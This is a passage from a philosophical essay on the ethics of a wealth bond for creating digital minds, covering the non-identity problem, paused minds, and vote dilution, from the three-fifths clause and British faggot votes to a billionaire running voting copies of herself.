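On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Running Ben's mind instead of Ada's produces 50 instead of 80, a shortfall of 30. But no mind has 30 less than it could have had, because Ben's could never have had more than 50 and Ada's never existed. The philosopher Rob Lawlor quotes a passage in which Parfit wrote that the objection in such cases must partly appeal to effects on "possible people who, if we had chosen differently, would have lived". The objection refers to them because we have to compare two sets of people, which does not mean that those who never lived have a complaint.

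In a different case, Ben's mind could have had 80 but got only 50 because Ben was careless. The shortfall is again 30, so on the total view the two outcomes are equally bad. But this time one mind has lost the whole 30, and it can complain to Ben.

If Ben's mind instead had a life worth 90, the bond would have added 10 to the total, even though Ada's treatment would have been exactly the same. If the place stayed empty because nobody could post the bond, the shortfall would be 80. So on the total view, a bond that leaves capacity unused can be much worse than one that gives it to the wrong mind.

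Someone who objects to the bond because of those 80 missing units has to accept that we have some reason to create happy minds in general. Teruji Thomas presumes that the total view and the procreation asymmetry directly disagree about what we ought to do, at least as far as impartial concern for well-being goes. The objector cannot use the total view to regret that Ada's mind was never created and also use the asymmetry to avoid a duty to create millions of others.

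### Whichever mind gets the place

In *Voices From Another World* (2007), Caspar Hare defends a view between Narveson's and the total view. He argues that we should sometimes ask how another person would have fared in someone's place, even if that other person never exists. "The mind in the last place" can refer specifically to Ben's mind, which could not have had a better life. It can also refer to whichever mind gets the place, and in that sense it would have been 30 better off without the bond.

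This resembles the boast of Parfit's general that he is always on the winning side, which is true only because he keeps changing sides. Whether it is more than wordplay probably depends on whether someone is responsible for whoever fills the position. A mother is responsible for her child, whichever child she has. An official who allocates computing capacity may likewise have some responsibility for whichever mind gets it. But Ben was never going to create Ada's mind, so Hare's point is worth the lawmakers' consideration but is no reason to criticise Ben.

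If Hare is right, Ada's mind matters because it shows how well off the mind created in the last available place could have been, but this does not give Ada's mind a claim. As Martin notes, Hare does not conclude that the child who actually exists is wronged either.

Johansson thinks a stranger candidate deserves attention. He suggests that when Wilma has a sick child now instead of a healthy one later, she makes a compound of the two children worse off. Similarly, the compound of Ada's mind and Ben's would have had 80 without the bond and has 50 with it. The compound is worse off in the ordinary comparative sense, but it is hard to see how it could have a claim, because one part does not exist and the other would not exist if the bond had not kept Ada out.

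### Can Ben's mind object to the bond?

The mind Ben created has bouts of panic, which are bad for it. If Ben could have created the same mind without them, it would have an ordinary complaint against him, and the bond would be irrelevant. It is harder to say whether the mind can complain if Ben could not have created it without the panic.

If Ben's mind complained about the bond, it would face the non-identity problem. Roberts and Wasserman give the example of a child with Down syndrome who complains that his father should have chosen a younger partner, which would have meant a different child. Ben's mind would be in the same position if it told the lawmakers they should have dropped the bond and let Ada have the place, because it would then never have been created.

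Rahul Kumar thinks that Ben's mind does not need to compare its life with the alternative to show that it was wronged. He builds on Scanlon's theory that we wrong people when we treat them in ways we could not justify to them. In his account, as Martin sets it out, we work out what people owe each other by thinking about types of people. For example, we can decide what an employer owes an employee before we know who will take the job. Whoever takes it is entitled to that treatment because she is an employee. Similarly, we might decide that creators and lawmakers owe any new mind a certain standard of care. If they fail to meet that standard for Ben's mind, they wrong it.

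Hurley and Weinberg agree with Kumar that being wronged is not about outcomes, but they object to one of his proposed principles, which forbids people responsible for a dependant from letting her suffer serious harm that they could have prevented without an unreasonable burden. Nobody could have prevented the panic in Ben's mind without preventing that mind from existing.

Martin asks whose reason for objecting this is. If it belongs to the type "new mind", then Kumar's theory is about what we owe to types, and a type is not a person. If it belongs to Ben's mind, then that mind is objecting that new minds do worse under the bond, even though it does not do worse itself. Martin gives an example close to that of Ada and Ben. The organiser of a programme for a painful disease must choose between two treatments. Treatment A works better than treatment B, but it costs more and suits different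 patients. If the organiser chooses B, a patient in the programme might say that future patients would have been better off with A. But under A she would have had no treatment, and a description of her interests should not leave that out.

Kumar could reply that we often have to act without knowing who will be affected. If the organiser does not know which treatment suits which patient, choosing B reduces every patient's chance of getting the better one. Martin accepts that this can give the patients a complaint, because each of them exists and might turn out to suit either treatment. But there was never a mind that might have turned out to be either Ada's or Ben's.

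Katz agrees with Kumar that thinking about types of people may show that an act is wrong, but denies that it shows the act wrongs the person it creates. Katz's example is Pebbles, who is blind because her mother would not wait two months before conceiving. Pebbles is happy to be alive and loves Mozart. Her blindness gives her a reason to object to what her mother did, but everything good in her life gives her a reason to accept it, and Katz thinks she could reasonably accept it. If Katz is right, Kumar's argument might show that the lawmakers should not have required a bond, but it would not show that they wronged Ben's mind.

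### Rights that a good life does not cancel

James Woodward, who devised the example of the racist airline, argues that people have specific rights, which cannot be added together into one interest in being as well off as possible. He also discusses Viktor Frankl, who believed he had benefited from insights he gained in a Nazi concentration camp. The Nazis violated Frankl's rights no matter how much he learned there. So someone may have violated the rights of Ben's mind even though its life is worth 50.

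Parfit replied that people's rights depend partly on their interests. If a surgeon amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, he does not violate her rights, because we can safely assume she would have agreed. We could likewise assume that Ben's mind would have agreed to its creation. Woodward answered that the surgeon never violates the woman's rights in the first place. But as Hurley and Weinberg point out, he did not explain what makes the surgeon different from the airline.

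Seana Shiffrin gives one possible explanation in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She uses "harm" in the broader sense that includes any pain or injury. The surgeon harms the woman to save her from a greater harm, which is different from harming someone without their consent only to give them a bonus. Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops cubes of gold from a plane as gifts for people on an island, and one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad on balance, because he can keep the gold, but the rich man still owes him an apology and compensation. Creating a mind does not rescue it from anything, so the good things in its life are like the gold and the panic is like the broken arm.

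If Shiffrin is right, Ben's mind can complain that it was given a life with 20 units of bad in it when nobody could have asked for its consent. Ada's mind would have had the same complaint. The complaint would apply to creators in general, including those who never had to post a bond, so it is not about the bond. The bond might even help, because a mind could claim compensation from the money.

Martin (2024), in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem*, doubts that complaints like this work within Scanlon's theory. Some of its followers argue that people can object to an act because it is bad for them, even if it is no worse than the alternative. Martin concludes that this is implausible when the objection is about well-being and the person's life is worth living. By that standard, Ben's mind could complain about its well-being if its life were worth minus 30, but not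 if it were worth 50.

### Does being glad to exist waive a claim?

Hurley and Weinberg base their answer on claims that do not depend on well-being. They compare these claims to those in negligence law, under which someone who carelessly injures you is responsible for the injury even if you benefit in other ways. Parfit's main reply was that a person with a life worth living would waive any such claim. Hurley and Weinberg consider two ways to interpret this reply.

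It could mean that Ben's mind would choose a life with panic over no life at all. But that is like agreeing at gunpoint, which does not excuse the person who benefits from the agreement. Or it could mean that the mind is glad Ben created it, which does not excuse Ben either. A surgeon who gives a sleeping woman a nose job without her consent wrongs her even if she likes her new nose. Hurley and Weinberg add that Parfit himself thought the young mother's son could be glad to exist and still judge that it would have been better if she had waited. If being glad is compatible with that criticism, it should also be compatible with saying that she wronged him.

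Another reason not to rely on a digital mind's gladness is that its designer could have built it in. Bostrom and Shulman think that AIs capable of evaluating their own creation should be designed and treated so that they are likely to approve of it. But they also think we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. If approval were enough to waive a claim, Ben could escape all responsibility by programming the mind he creates to be grateful.

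This still leaves open what Ben's mind had a claim to. Hurley and Weinberg do not set a standard of care for creators, but they think it should depend partly on whether the creator could easily have done better for future people and whether he respectfully considered their claims. They do not think ordinary procreation violates a child's claims. So Ben's mind might have a good case if Ben ran the first file he found as a joke, when a few days' work would have given him a happier mind to run. Its case would be much weaker if he had worked hard on the design and could not improve it.

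It is harder to extend this complaint to the lawmakers. They required the bond so that new minds would have electricity and hardware, which suggests they did consider those minds' claims. Ben's mind could object if the lawmakers knew the bond would give places to careless creators and did not care. But it could make the same objection to a lottery that favoured careless creators. It cannot complain on its own behalf that the bond was unfair to Ada. Many people exist because of an injustice to someone else, such as a war that brought their parents together, and that does not make them victims of the injustice.

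### When the missing mind is a file

We can say exactly which file the bond kept Ada from running, whereas we usually have no idea who a couple's child would have been had they conceived one. *Creating human beings* distinguishes decisions that determine which individual comes into being from "fixed-identity" decisions about whether to bring a specific individual into the world, such as whether to end a pregnancy because the fetus has Down syndrome. Whether Ada may run a finished file seems to be a fixed-identity decision.

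This makes it easier to say which mind is missing, but it does not give that mind a claim. Ada's file can specify every detail of a mind, just as drawings can specify every bolt in an unbuilt bridge, without there being anyone who wants to live or has anything to lose. Narveson left the missing mind off his list because it does not exist, and knowing its name would not change that.

The file may not identify a single mind. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Suppose Ada could run her file on two machines at once. One copy spends its first day talking to Ada and the other to her brother, so they soon have different memories and plans. If they are two minds, the file is more like a recipe, and there is no answer to which one the bond kept from existing. If they are one mind running in two places, the file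 identifies a particular mind, but that mind exists as soon as anyone runs the file.

Suppose Ada gives Ben her file, and he posts the bond and runs it instead of his own. The mind she designed now exists and has a life worth 80, so the bond has not changed the population. Ada still could not create a mind herself, while Ben could because he had more money. The fairness objection therefore still applies, but the make-up objection does not.

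Now suppose that Ben looks after the mind less well than Ada would have, so that its life is worth 60. If it is the same mind whoever runs it, the bond has made it 20 worse off. This would be a rare case in which a wealth gate harms a new mind in the ordinary comparative sense. But this depends on whether the file alone determines which individual exists. If identity also depends on who runs the file, or on what happens to the mind in its first few hours, then Ada would have created a different mind and the non-identity problem returns.

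It can also be hard to know that a mind will never exist. If another place becomes free next year, Ada may be able to run her file then, and the bond will only have delayed the mind's creation. Even if someone deletes the last copy before anyone has run it, that destroys Ada's work without ending a mind's life.

### A mind that has already lived

The case would be different if Ada's mind had already run. Suppose she started it a year before the law passed, and it has made friends and begun to write a novel. Its life so far is worth 5, and it can expect another 75. The data centre pauses it for repairs and saves its state to a disk. By the time the repairs are finished, the new law is in force, and it treats restarting a mind as creating one. Ada cannot post the bond, so Ben's new mind takes the place.

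The paused mind is now a file on a disk, like an unrun design, but it is someone whose life has been interrupted. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive by becoming a computer emulation, much as a patient survives a coma and wakes up. They also think moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival. If so, a mind can presumably survive a pause too, and it loses something if nobody ever restarts it. The paused mind is on Narveson's list, with a life worth 5 that could have been worth 80. On Roberts's view, its loss of 75 counts in full, because it has already existed.

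The total view gives the paused mind no such priority. Restarting it would add 75, so on this view it should get the place if Ben's new mind would have a life worth 50, but the new mind should get it if a better design would give that mind a life worth 80. Most people would reject the second conclusion, just as they would object if a hospital let a patient die so that someone could have a slightly happier baby.

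A bond for restarting therefore makes the survival of an existing mind depend on how much money its creator has, and is not really a rule about creating minds. The paused mind could thus have a claim against the lawmakers that an unrun design cannot have. It may not have a claim to run immediately. If it is safely stored, a ten-year wait might seem to it like no time at all, although it might find that its friends had moved on. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of some early AIs so that they can receive benefits later, which would make sense only if a stored mind can wait.

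A file can contain memories of a life without being a paused mind. Suppose Ada saves a copy of her mind while the original keeps running. The copy would remember making friends and starting the novel, but leaving it switched off would not end anyone's life, because the original is still living that life. If someone then destroyed the original, the copy might be the only way for that mind to survive.

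Some designs may also be impossible to produce without running them first. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, needed very long training before she could think clearly. If Ada's file came from a similar process and some of that processing was conscious, a mind has already lived, even if Ada has never run the finished version. Lawmakers would have to know how Ada made the file to tell whether the bond is keeping a new mind from starting or an old one from continuing.

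## The three-fifths clause: political weight gained by owning people

Joel's neighbours exist, unlike a mind that nobody ever runs, and they may worry that he could use his money to gain political weight. Something like this happened in the United States before the Civil War, when the Constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress because of the people enslaved there, who could not vote.

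The Constitutional Convention of 1787 agreed to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population, so it had to decide whom to count. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation in U.S. House* (2021), southern states wanted to count all enslaved people and northern states wanted to count none. The delegates compromised by counting the free population plus three-fifths of the enslaved population when dividing both House seats and direct taxes among the states. The clause also affected who became president, because each state has as many presidential electors as it has members of Congress.

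*Not Three Fifths of a Person*, an essay on the ratification debates, calls it misleading to say that the clause treated a slave as three-fifths of a person. This common description makes it sound as if a higher fraction would have been better for the enslaved, but they had more reason to want a fraction of zero, because counting them gained Southern states seats. For that reason, Southerners such as James Madison readily acknowledged that enslaved people were people.

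### Virginia and Massachusetts in 1793

After the 1790 census, Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people counted and ignored the remainder. The census figures appear in Rosin (2018), *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*. Virginia had 454,983 free people and about 292,600 enslaved people. Three-fifths of 292,600 is about 175,600, so Virginia counted as having about 630,600 people. Dividing by 33,000 gives 19.1, so Virginia got 19 seats. Counting only free people would have given it 13.8, or 13 seats.

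The same calculation shows how much the clause mattered for states with similar free populations:

| State | Free people | Seats if no enslaved people counted | Seats under the clause | Seats if everyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 475,327 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Virginia | 454,983 | 13 | 19 | 22 |
| South Carolina | 141,979 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| New Hampshire | 141,727 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Massachusetts had about 20,000 more free people than Virginia but five fewer House seats. Virginia had one seat for every 23,900 free people and Massachusetts one for every 34,000, so a free Virginian had about 1.4 times as much weight in the House as a free person in Massachusetts.

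The clause gave extra weight to everyone who could vote in a state with many enslaved people, whether or not they were slaveholders. A planter who enslaved 100 people added 60 to Virginia's count, far too few to gain it a seat, and he cast one ballot like any other voter. A neighbour who could vote but owned nobody gained just as much weight. John Quincy Adams, the future president, was therefore not quite right when he wrote in his diary in 1820 that masters had "nearly a double share of representation". Rael finds in *A Compact for the Good of America?* that southern votes were only slightly more powerful than northern ones at first but nearly twice as powerful by the eve of the Civil War.

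### Extra seats and the election of 1800

The clause added 15 seats to a House of 105. Fourteen were in the South, and the other was in New York, which had 21,324 enslaved people. Rael also counts 14 extra southern seats and calculates that they cut the North's lead in the House from 19.0 percent to 8.6 percent. He reports that the clause changed the result of more than 55 percent of roll-call votes in the Congress of 1799–1801. He thinks the clause was also responsible for the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which cleared Native people from land that settlers and planters wanted. If so, the clause harmed people who were neither enslaved nor northern voters.

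Whether these seats were "extra" depends on who one thinks should count toward a state's representation. Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution's Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) says that in 1850 the South had about 39 percent of the country's total population, free and enslaved, and 38 percent of House seats. If everyone counts equally, the South had slightly too few seats.

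The three-fifths clause counted enslaved people toward House seats without giving them anyone to represent them. It is normal to count people who can't vote, and free children were counted in full without complaint. But parents usually want what is good for their children, so a member of Congress who pleases the parents will often serve the children too. Slaveholders wanted to keep the people they enslaved, so a member who pleased them would defend slavery.

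The most famous claim about the clause is that it made Thomas Jefferson president. In 1800 he beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65. The historian William Freehling calculated that without the clause Adams would probably have won by 63 to 61. Garry Wills, writing in The New York Review of Books, agrees that Jefferson won with the clause's help. Rael attributes Jefferson's margin to five extra electors from Virginia. The census figures imply six, but Jefferson would still have led by 67 to 65 without them, so the clause could have decided the election only through its combined effect on several states.

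Rosin doubts that it did. He first corrects Freehling's calculation by removing New York's extra elector and working out how Maryland and North Carolina would have voted with fewer districts. Adams then wins by 64 to 59. But Rosin argues that Congress would not have used 33,000 people per seat if it had been counting only free people. It would have chosen a number between 25,000 and 30,000, and the winner depends on which:

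- At 25,000 to 27,000, Adams almost certainly wins.
- At 28,000, Jefferson wins by 71 to 70.
- At 29,000, they tie with 67 each.
- At 30,000, it depends on how North Carolina draws its eleven districts. Rosin had a computer generate about 50,000 possible maps, and Jefferson won with about a quarter of them.

Rosin thinks the clause more plausibly decided the election of 1824. No candidate won a majority, so the House chose among the top three and elected John Quincy Adams, who had complained about the masters' double share. Rosin calculates that without the clause, House Speaker Henry Clay would have finished third instead of fourth and might well have become president.

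### What the clause did to enslaved people and to northern voters

Slavery wronged the people held in it whether or not the Constitution counted them. The three-fifths clause wronged them further by using their presence to give more political power to the people holding them captive. This probably made them worse off, since the extra seats in Congress went to members who could vote to protect slavery. But the clause would have wronged them even if those seats had never changed the outcome of a vote, just as a stranger who naps in your bed without permission wrongs you even if he damages nothing.

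Northern voters had a much smaller complaint. Massachusetts held 14 of 105 seats, and it would have held 14 of 90 if Congress had counted only free people and kept the same number of people per seat. Its voters therefore lost about a seventh of their weight in the House, but they kept their votes, wages and families.

The clause may not have wronged northerners at all. Their states had agreed to it and got something in return. According to Jensen's *Three-fifths Clause*, the slave states hated having to accept direct taxes on the same basis as seats. The same Convention gave every state two senators, which also diluted the votes of people in large states. A northerner could reply that he was born after 1787 and had agreed to nothing, and that a compromise between large and small states is different from a reward for slavery. That seems right, but the reward is so objectionable mostly because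 of what it did to the enslaved.

Some northerners wanted to correct only the smaller wrong. William Ely, a Massachusetts Federalist, proposed an amendment to abolish the clause, arguing that the union had to secure "to all Free Citizens, equal political rights". If he had succeeded, Virginia would have lost its six extra seats, and a free person in Massachusetts would have had roughly the same political weight as a free person in Virginia. But Virginia's 292,600 enslaved people would have remained enslaved. The amendment might have helped them eventually by weakening slavery's defenders in Congress, but it would not have given them anything they were owed.

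Counting everyone in full did not solve the problem either. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment replaced the three-fifths rule with a count of whole persons. It also provided for reducing a state's representation if the state kept men from voting, but Congress never enforced this. As Rosin notes, southern states went on to disenfranchise almost all their Black citizens. These free citizens now counted in full towards seats they had no say in filling.

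The non-identity problem does not affect the main complaint here. A girl born into slavery in 1820 would probably never have existed if the Convention had abolished slavery, because her parents might never have met. But she is complaining about being enslaved, not about being created, and the people who hold her wrong her every day because they could free her and do not.

### Buying votes with land

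British landowners could gain extra votes more directly. In county elections, men needed a certain amount of property to vote. A landowner could split one property among several friends or relatives, so that each owned just enough to qualify, and expect them to vote as he wished. People called these "faggot votes". The word meant a bundle of firewood, and had also come to mean a man listed on a military roll only to make up the numbers.

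Parliament tried to stop this early with the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, which cancelled any transfer of property made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote for each house. People evaded the Act for nearly two centuries. *'A distant and whiggish country'* describes how people in Scotland openly bought and sold voting qualifications before 1832. Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1820 about a county where 18 of the 20 votes came from feudal titles detached from the land, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

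In Exeter in 1877, someone created 32 rights to receive rent from a single house, each with a vote. An MP complained that this evaded the 1695 Act. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary replied that he personally objected to faggot votes, but he understood that the official who checked the register had allowed these, and he saw no pressing need to change the law.

The Spectator described a larger scheme in February 1880. Conservatives had reportedly created 260 faggot votes in the Scottish county of Midlothian to keep out William Gladstone, a former Liberal prime minister. Fifteen people, including a Lincolnshire landowner and several Edinburgh lawyers, had together bought houses that brought in £75 a year, or £5 per person, which was enough to give each of them a vote. A clergyman from South Devon had bought a shop with a back apartment. Britain had introduced the secret ballot in 1872,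 so nobody could check how these men voted, and the organisers had to rely on people who already agreed with them.

The scheme failed. UK Parliament's *UK general election results* gives Gladstone 1,579 votes and his opponent 1,368. If all 260 men voted as intended, they supplied almost a fifth of the losing side's total. The Liberals may also have created votes, since The Spectator reported that they were threatening or carrying out reprisals.

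Parliament restricted the splitting of property for votes in the boroughs in 1867 and in the counties in 1884, but let existing faggot voters keep their votes for life. Rich men could also still vote in every constituency where they had enough property. Hansard (1910) records an MP's complaint that four brothers with offices and depots around London had cast 120 votes at the last general election. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men regardless of property, which left little reason to split land. It also limited plural voting that year and abolished it in 1948.

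The 1695 Act was hard to enforce partly because it depended on why someone had transferred the property. The clergyman could always say he wanted a shop. A law against creating minds for political reasons would have the same weakness, because Joel could say he wanted company. Parliament had more success when it stopped making the vote depend on property.

Faggot votes are a purer example of dilution than the three-fifths clause, because the men who received them took part willingly and so were not wronged by the scheme. If it wronged anyone, it wronged Midlothian's other voters.

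### When the new resident is free and can vote

In both countries, wealth brought political weight because the law attached that weight to something people could own. A wealth gate could have the same effect if digital minds were property. Suppose a country has one seat for every 100,000 residents, and it counts digital minds as residents but does not let them vote. OpenMind, the company that made Emma, runs 300,000 copies of her in one town. The town gains three seats, and its human voters choose who fills them. This is very close to the three-fifths clause. If the government stopped counting the copies, voters elsewhere would regain their share of seats, but OpenMind would still be selling the copies' labour. The copies would have the same complaint even if OpenMind had posted a bond for every one of them.

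The mind Joel helped pay to create is in a different position if it is free and has its own vote. He does not own it and cannot cast its ballot, and it might come to dislike his politics and vote against him. If he designed it to agree with him, his neighbours have more reason to worry, but it is still a citizen with its own interests, which Joel may not share. An extra seat for Virginia's slaveholders did nothing for the people they enslaved, whereas this mind can use its vote to protect itself from Joel as well as from others.

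This makes it harder to give the neighbours what they want. Leaving enslaved people out of the count would have taken nothing from them. Cancelling the Devon clergyman's vote in Midlothian would have taken away his say in a county where he did not live. But Joel's mind has only one vote, in the country where it lives, and without it the mind would be subject to laws it had no part in making. If his neighbours want to protect their share of political power without wronging the mind, they have to object to the number of minds Joel may create, and do so before this one exists.

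## Copies that vote: when existing people's political weight is diluted

Joel's one new voter makes almost no difference to his neighbours, but someone richer could create a great many. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make any number of exact copies of themselves. They expect that countries would then change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones".

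Suppose Vera, a billionaire, lives in a country with 1,000,000 voters where every digital mind gets a vote. She has her brain emulated on a computer and runs 200,000 copies of the emulation, all of which vote as she does. The electorate grows to 1,200,000, so every other voter's share of the total vote falls by a sixth. Vera and her copies now cast 200,001 votes, about a sixth of the total.

She could change the result with far fewer copies. If the original voters split 520,000 to 480,000 and Vera is on the losing side, 40,001 loyal copies would let her side win by one vote, although everyone else's share of the vote would fall by less than 4 percent.

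If the bond is $200,000 per copy, Vera has to set aside about $8 billion. Without a bond, and with hardware at $10,000 per copy, she would need only about $400 million. So the bond protects other voters, but the very richest could still afford to make the copies. It also protects small places much less. In a town where 1,000 voters split 520 to 480, reversing the result would take 41 copies, and their bonds would total $8.2 million.

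### Newcomers who make up their own minds

Suppose Vera makes no copies, but 200,000 people unconnected to her move to the country and gain the vote. Each existing voter again loses a sixth of their share, yet hardly anyone would say this wrongs them. When women gained the vote, each man's share of the electorate fell by roughly half, and men lost nothing they were entitled to keep. A country could honor a claim to a fixed share of the vote only by keeping other people from voting.

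Newcomers can also change the result. If they favour Vera's side by 60 to 40, the election is a tie at 600,000 votes each, and with a slightly bigger margin her side would win. The old majority might be dismayed, but it could not say that anyone had stolen the election.

The arithmetic is the same for copies that do not all stay loyal. If a fraction *d* of Vera's copies vote against her, each copy improves her side's margin by 1 − 2*d* votes on average. To overcome a deficit of 40,000 votes, she needs more than

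40,000 / (1 − 2*d*)

copies. If one in ten votes against her, she needs 50,001. If four in ten do, she needs 200,001, just one more than the number of newcomers who produced the tie. If half do, no number is enough.

Copies and newcomers can have the same effect on the count, but nobody picked the newcomers for their votes. Vera chose voters who would agree with her, decided how many to add, and could add more if her side fell further behind. She may not be able to give the copies orders, but she doesn't need to if she can choose who gets created, because an exact copy shares her opinions and so votes as she does.

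This would be objectionable even if wealth had nothing to do with it. If Vera had won the right to make 200,000 copies in a lottery open to everyone, Marta and the other voters would have lost just as much power to her. Equal access to copying would solve the problem only if everyone used it. If each of the million voters ran one loyal copy, each ballot would be worth half as much, but the vote would still split 52 to 48. But people who did not want to create a mind for the sake of an election would lose influence, and some might create one they had no wish to look after.

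Competition among the rich would not help much either. If an opponent matched Vera's 200,000 copies, the original majority would still win, by 720,000 to 680,000. But two people and their copies would cast more than a quarter of all votes, and politicians would have to keep at least one of the two happy.

Marta's main complaint as a voter is therefore that one person could choose a large part of the electorate. The bond gives her a further complaint, because it lets people like Vera do this but never people like Marta.

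### Alabama's senators

American law treats the weakening of a vote as a wrong to the voter. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. Sims*, from 1964. Alabama was still using legislative districts from 1901, although its population had grown and moved since then. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, had one state senator, and so did Lowndes County, with 15,417. A Lowndes resident therefore had about 41 times as much weight in the state senate. Districts with about a quarter of the population could elect a majority of the senators.

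The Court held that diluting someone's vote can deny her the right to vote as effectively as keeping her from the polls. It compared Alabama's districts to a law that let some people vote two, five or ten times. It treated the right as belonging to individual voters, and wrote that legislators represent "people, not trees or acres". On this reasoning, Marta can have a complaint of her own even though she still has a ballot.

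The ruling also fits the judgement about newcomers. The Court described the expansion of the right to vote as part of the country's history and cited the constitutional amendments that extended it to more people, including women. Each amendment reduced every existing voter's share of the electorate. So the dilution the Court condemned must be a loss of weight relative to other people, not just a smaller share.

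But Alabama gave some people's votes more weight than others', while Vera's country gives Marta and each copy one equal vote. If the copies were just programs that filled in ballots, Vera would be doing something very like stuffing a ballot box, which the Court listed as another form of dilution. If instead each copy is a person who has to live under the country's laws, then 200,001 people have each voted once, and a court that followed the Alabama ruling would probably have to protect all of their votes.

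The case also shows the risk of putting off the problem. Alabama's voters had little hope of changing the districts through politics. Amending the state constitution required three-fifths of both houses, where many members benefited from the old districts, and voters could not propose an amendment themselves. Copies could be just as hard to outvote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds became a huge majority, democratic principles would entitle them to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. If Vera ran 3,000,000 copies, they would be three-quarters of the electorate and could repeal any limit on making more.

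Shulman and Bostrom also consider using loyal voters to protect humans. They suggest that we might create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold a fair settlement, so that it stays in place once machines outnumber people. Anyone who objects to Vera's copies because she chose them for their opinions has reason to object to these minds too. The two cases would differ if the whole country decided what the new minds should support, and if they supported everyone's basic rights rather than one party's candidate. But voters who later wanted to change the settlement would have much the same complaint as Marta.

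### Residents who cannot vote

The state could let the copies live in the country without voting, but this might not protect other voters. In the Supreme Court case *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), two Texans challenged their state's senate districts, which had roughly equal populations but different numbers of eligible voters. The highest and lowest numbers of eligible voters differed by more than 40 percent of the average. Both plaintiffs lived in districts with many eligible voters, so their votes counted for less.

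The plaintiffs wanted each district to have the same number of eligible voters. The Court ruled that Texas could instead give each district the same number of residents, because representatives serve everyone who lives in their district. Children can't vote, but they have a stake in the schools, and other nonvoters may need their representative's help with a public benefits office.

If Vera's country draws its districts by total population, as Texas does, the copies can shift power without voting. Suppose all 200,000 run in a city with 40,000 humans, and assume for simplicity that every human is a voter. The country has 1,200,000 residents and ten seats, or one seat for every 120,000 residents. The city has 240,000 residents, so its 40,000 humans elect two representatives, while the other 960,000 humans elect eight. A human in the city therefore has six times as much voting weight as one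 elsewhere. The three-fifths clause gave voters in slave states the same kind of advantage.

Drawing districts by eligible voters would remove this advantage. The Supreme Court left open whether a state may do so. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, thought states may choose any population base that does not discriminate. But if a state counted only eligible voters, the 200,000 copies would live under laws made by politicians who did not need their votes and gained no seats from their presence.

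It is also unclear who should decide whether the copies may vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that an electorate cannot settle its own membership by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote on that question. For example, humans voting alone might exclude the copies by 520,000 to 480,000, but if the 200,000 copies also voted, they and their human supporters would win by 680,000 to 520,000.

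Goodin argues that people should have a say in decisions that may affect their interests. A rival view gives a say to those who must obey the laws. The two views disagree about foreigners, who do not live under a country's laws but may be affected by its decisions. Vera's copies qualify under both views because they live in the country permanently.

### One vote for Vera and all her copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share her own voting power with them. Vera and her 200,000 copies would then have one vote between them, or 1/200,001 each. The total would stay at 1,000,000 votes, and Marta's vote would carry the same weight as before. Vera would have no electoral reason to make copies, and she would risk losing control of her one vote if they came to disagree with her.

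This protects Marta at the copies' expense. Suppose the legislature considers a tax on computing that would force most of the copies to run more slowly. The copies are a sixth of the population, but they and Vera together have only a millionth of the vote. If Vera made just one copy, she and the copy would have half a vote each. In the Alabama case, the Supreme Court quoted Justice Hugo Black's earlier remark that no one would deny that the Constitution forbids giving some citizens "a half-vote and others a full vote".

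Later copies would have even less. If a copy with half a vote copied itself and had to split that half equally, each would have a quarter. After ten halvings of the original vote, the newest copy would have 1/1,024 of a vote, whereas a human's distant descendants each get a whole one.

Sharing one vote is easiest to defend on the day Vera makes the copies. They all have her memories, opinions and plans, so a single vote may express what each of them wants. Ten years later, they may lead different lives and support opposite parties. A shared vote would then deny some of them a say they need. The state could give a copy a full vote once it had lived apart from the others for long enough. But Vera could plan ahead by making copies early, and those that changed least would be the most useful to her because they would be the most likely to vote as she does.

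Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for duplicates. It is harder to apply to Joel's mind, which has its own design and never had Joel's memories. Making that mind share his vote would be like telling a wife that she needs no vote because her husband has one.

### The same status but a smaller vote

The suggestion also seems to conflict with a principle that the same paper discusses, which is that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences matter equally, however they came to exist. Suppose two digital minds think and feel exactly alike. One would have a full vote because a couple designed it from scratch, while the other would have 1/200,001 of a vote because it is one of Vera's copies.

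Bostrom and Shulman answer, as they do about reproduction, that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. In their example, a life-saving treatment should perhaps go to the younger of two patients with the same moral status, because the younger one will benefit more. They add that if someone illegally mass-produced copies, a state might limit those copies' political power, which would reduce both the incentive to make them and the damage they could do.

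The medical example only partly supports the voting example. The younger patient gets priority because she has more to gain, but a copy has as much to gain from a say in the laws as anyone else. The reason to give it less say must therefore come from what its creator did and how that affects other voters.

That can still be a strong reason. If illegal copies got full votes at once, Vera could run 40,001 of them the night before an election, accept her punishment and keep the government she had chosen. But limiting their votes punishes the copies for an offence they did not commit, as the German marriage laws punished the children of couples who had been refused permission to marry. The limit is even harder to justify if Vera made the copies legally, because the state could have protected Marta by limiting their number in advance, without reducing anyone's vote.

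A waiting period might be fairer, because it would depend on a mind's age and not its origin. Human children usually wait 18 years to vote, and this doesn't imply that they matter less. If every new mind had to wait that long, Vera could not use her copies to win the next election.

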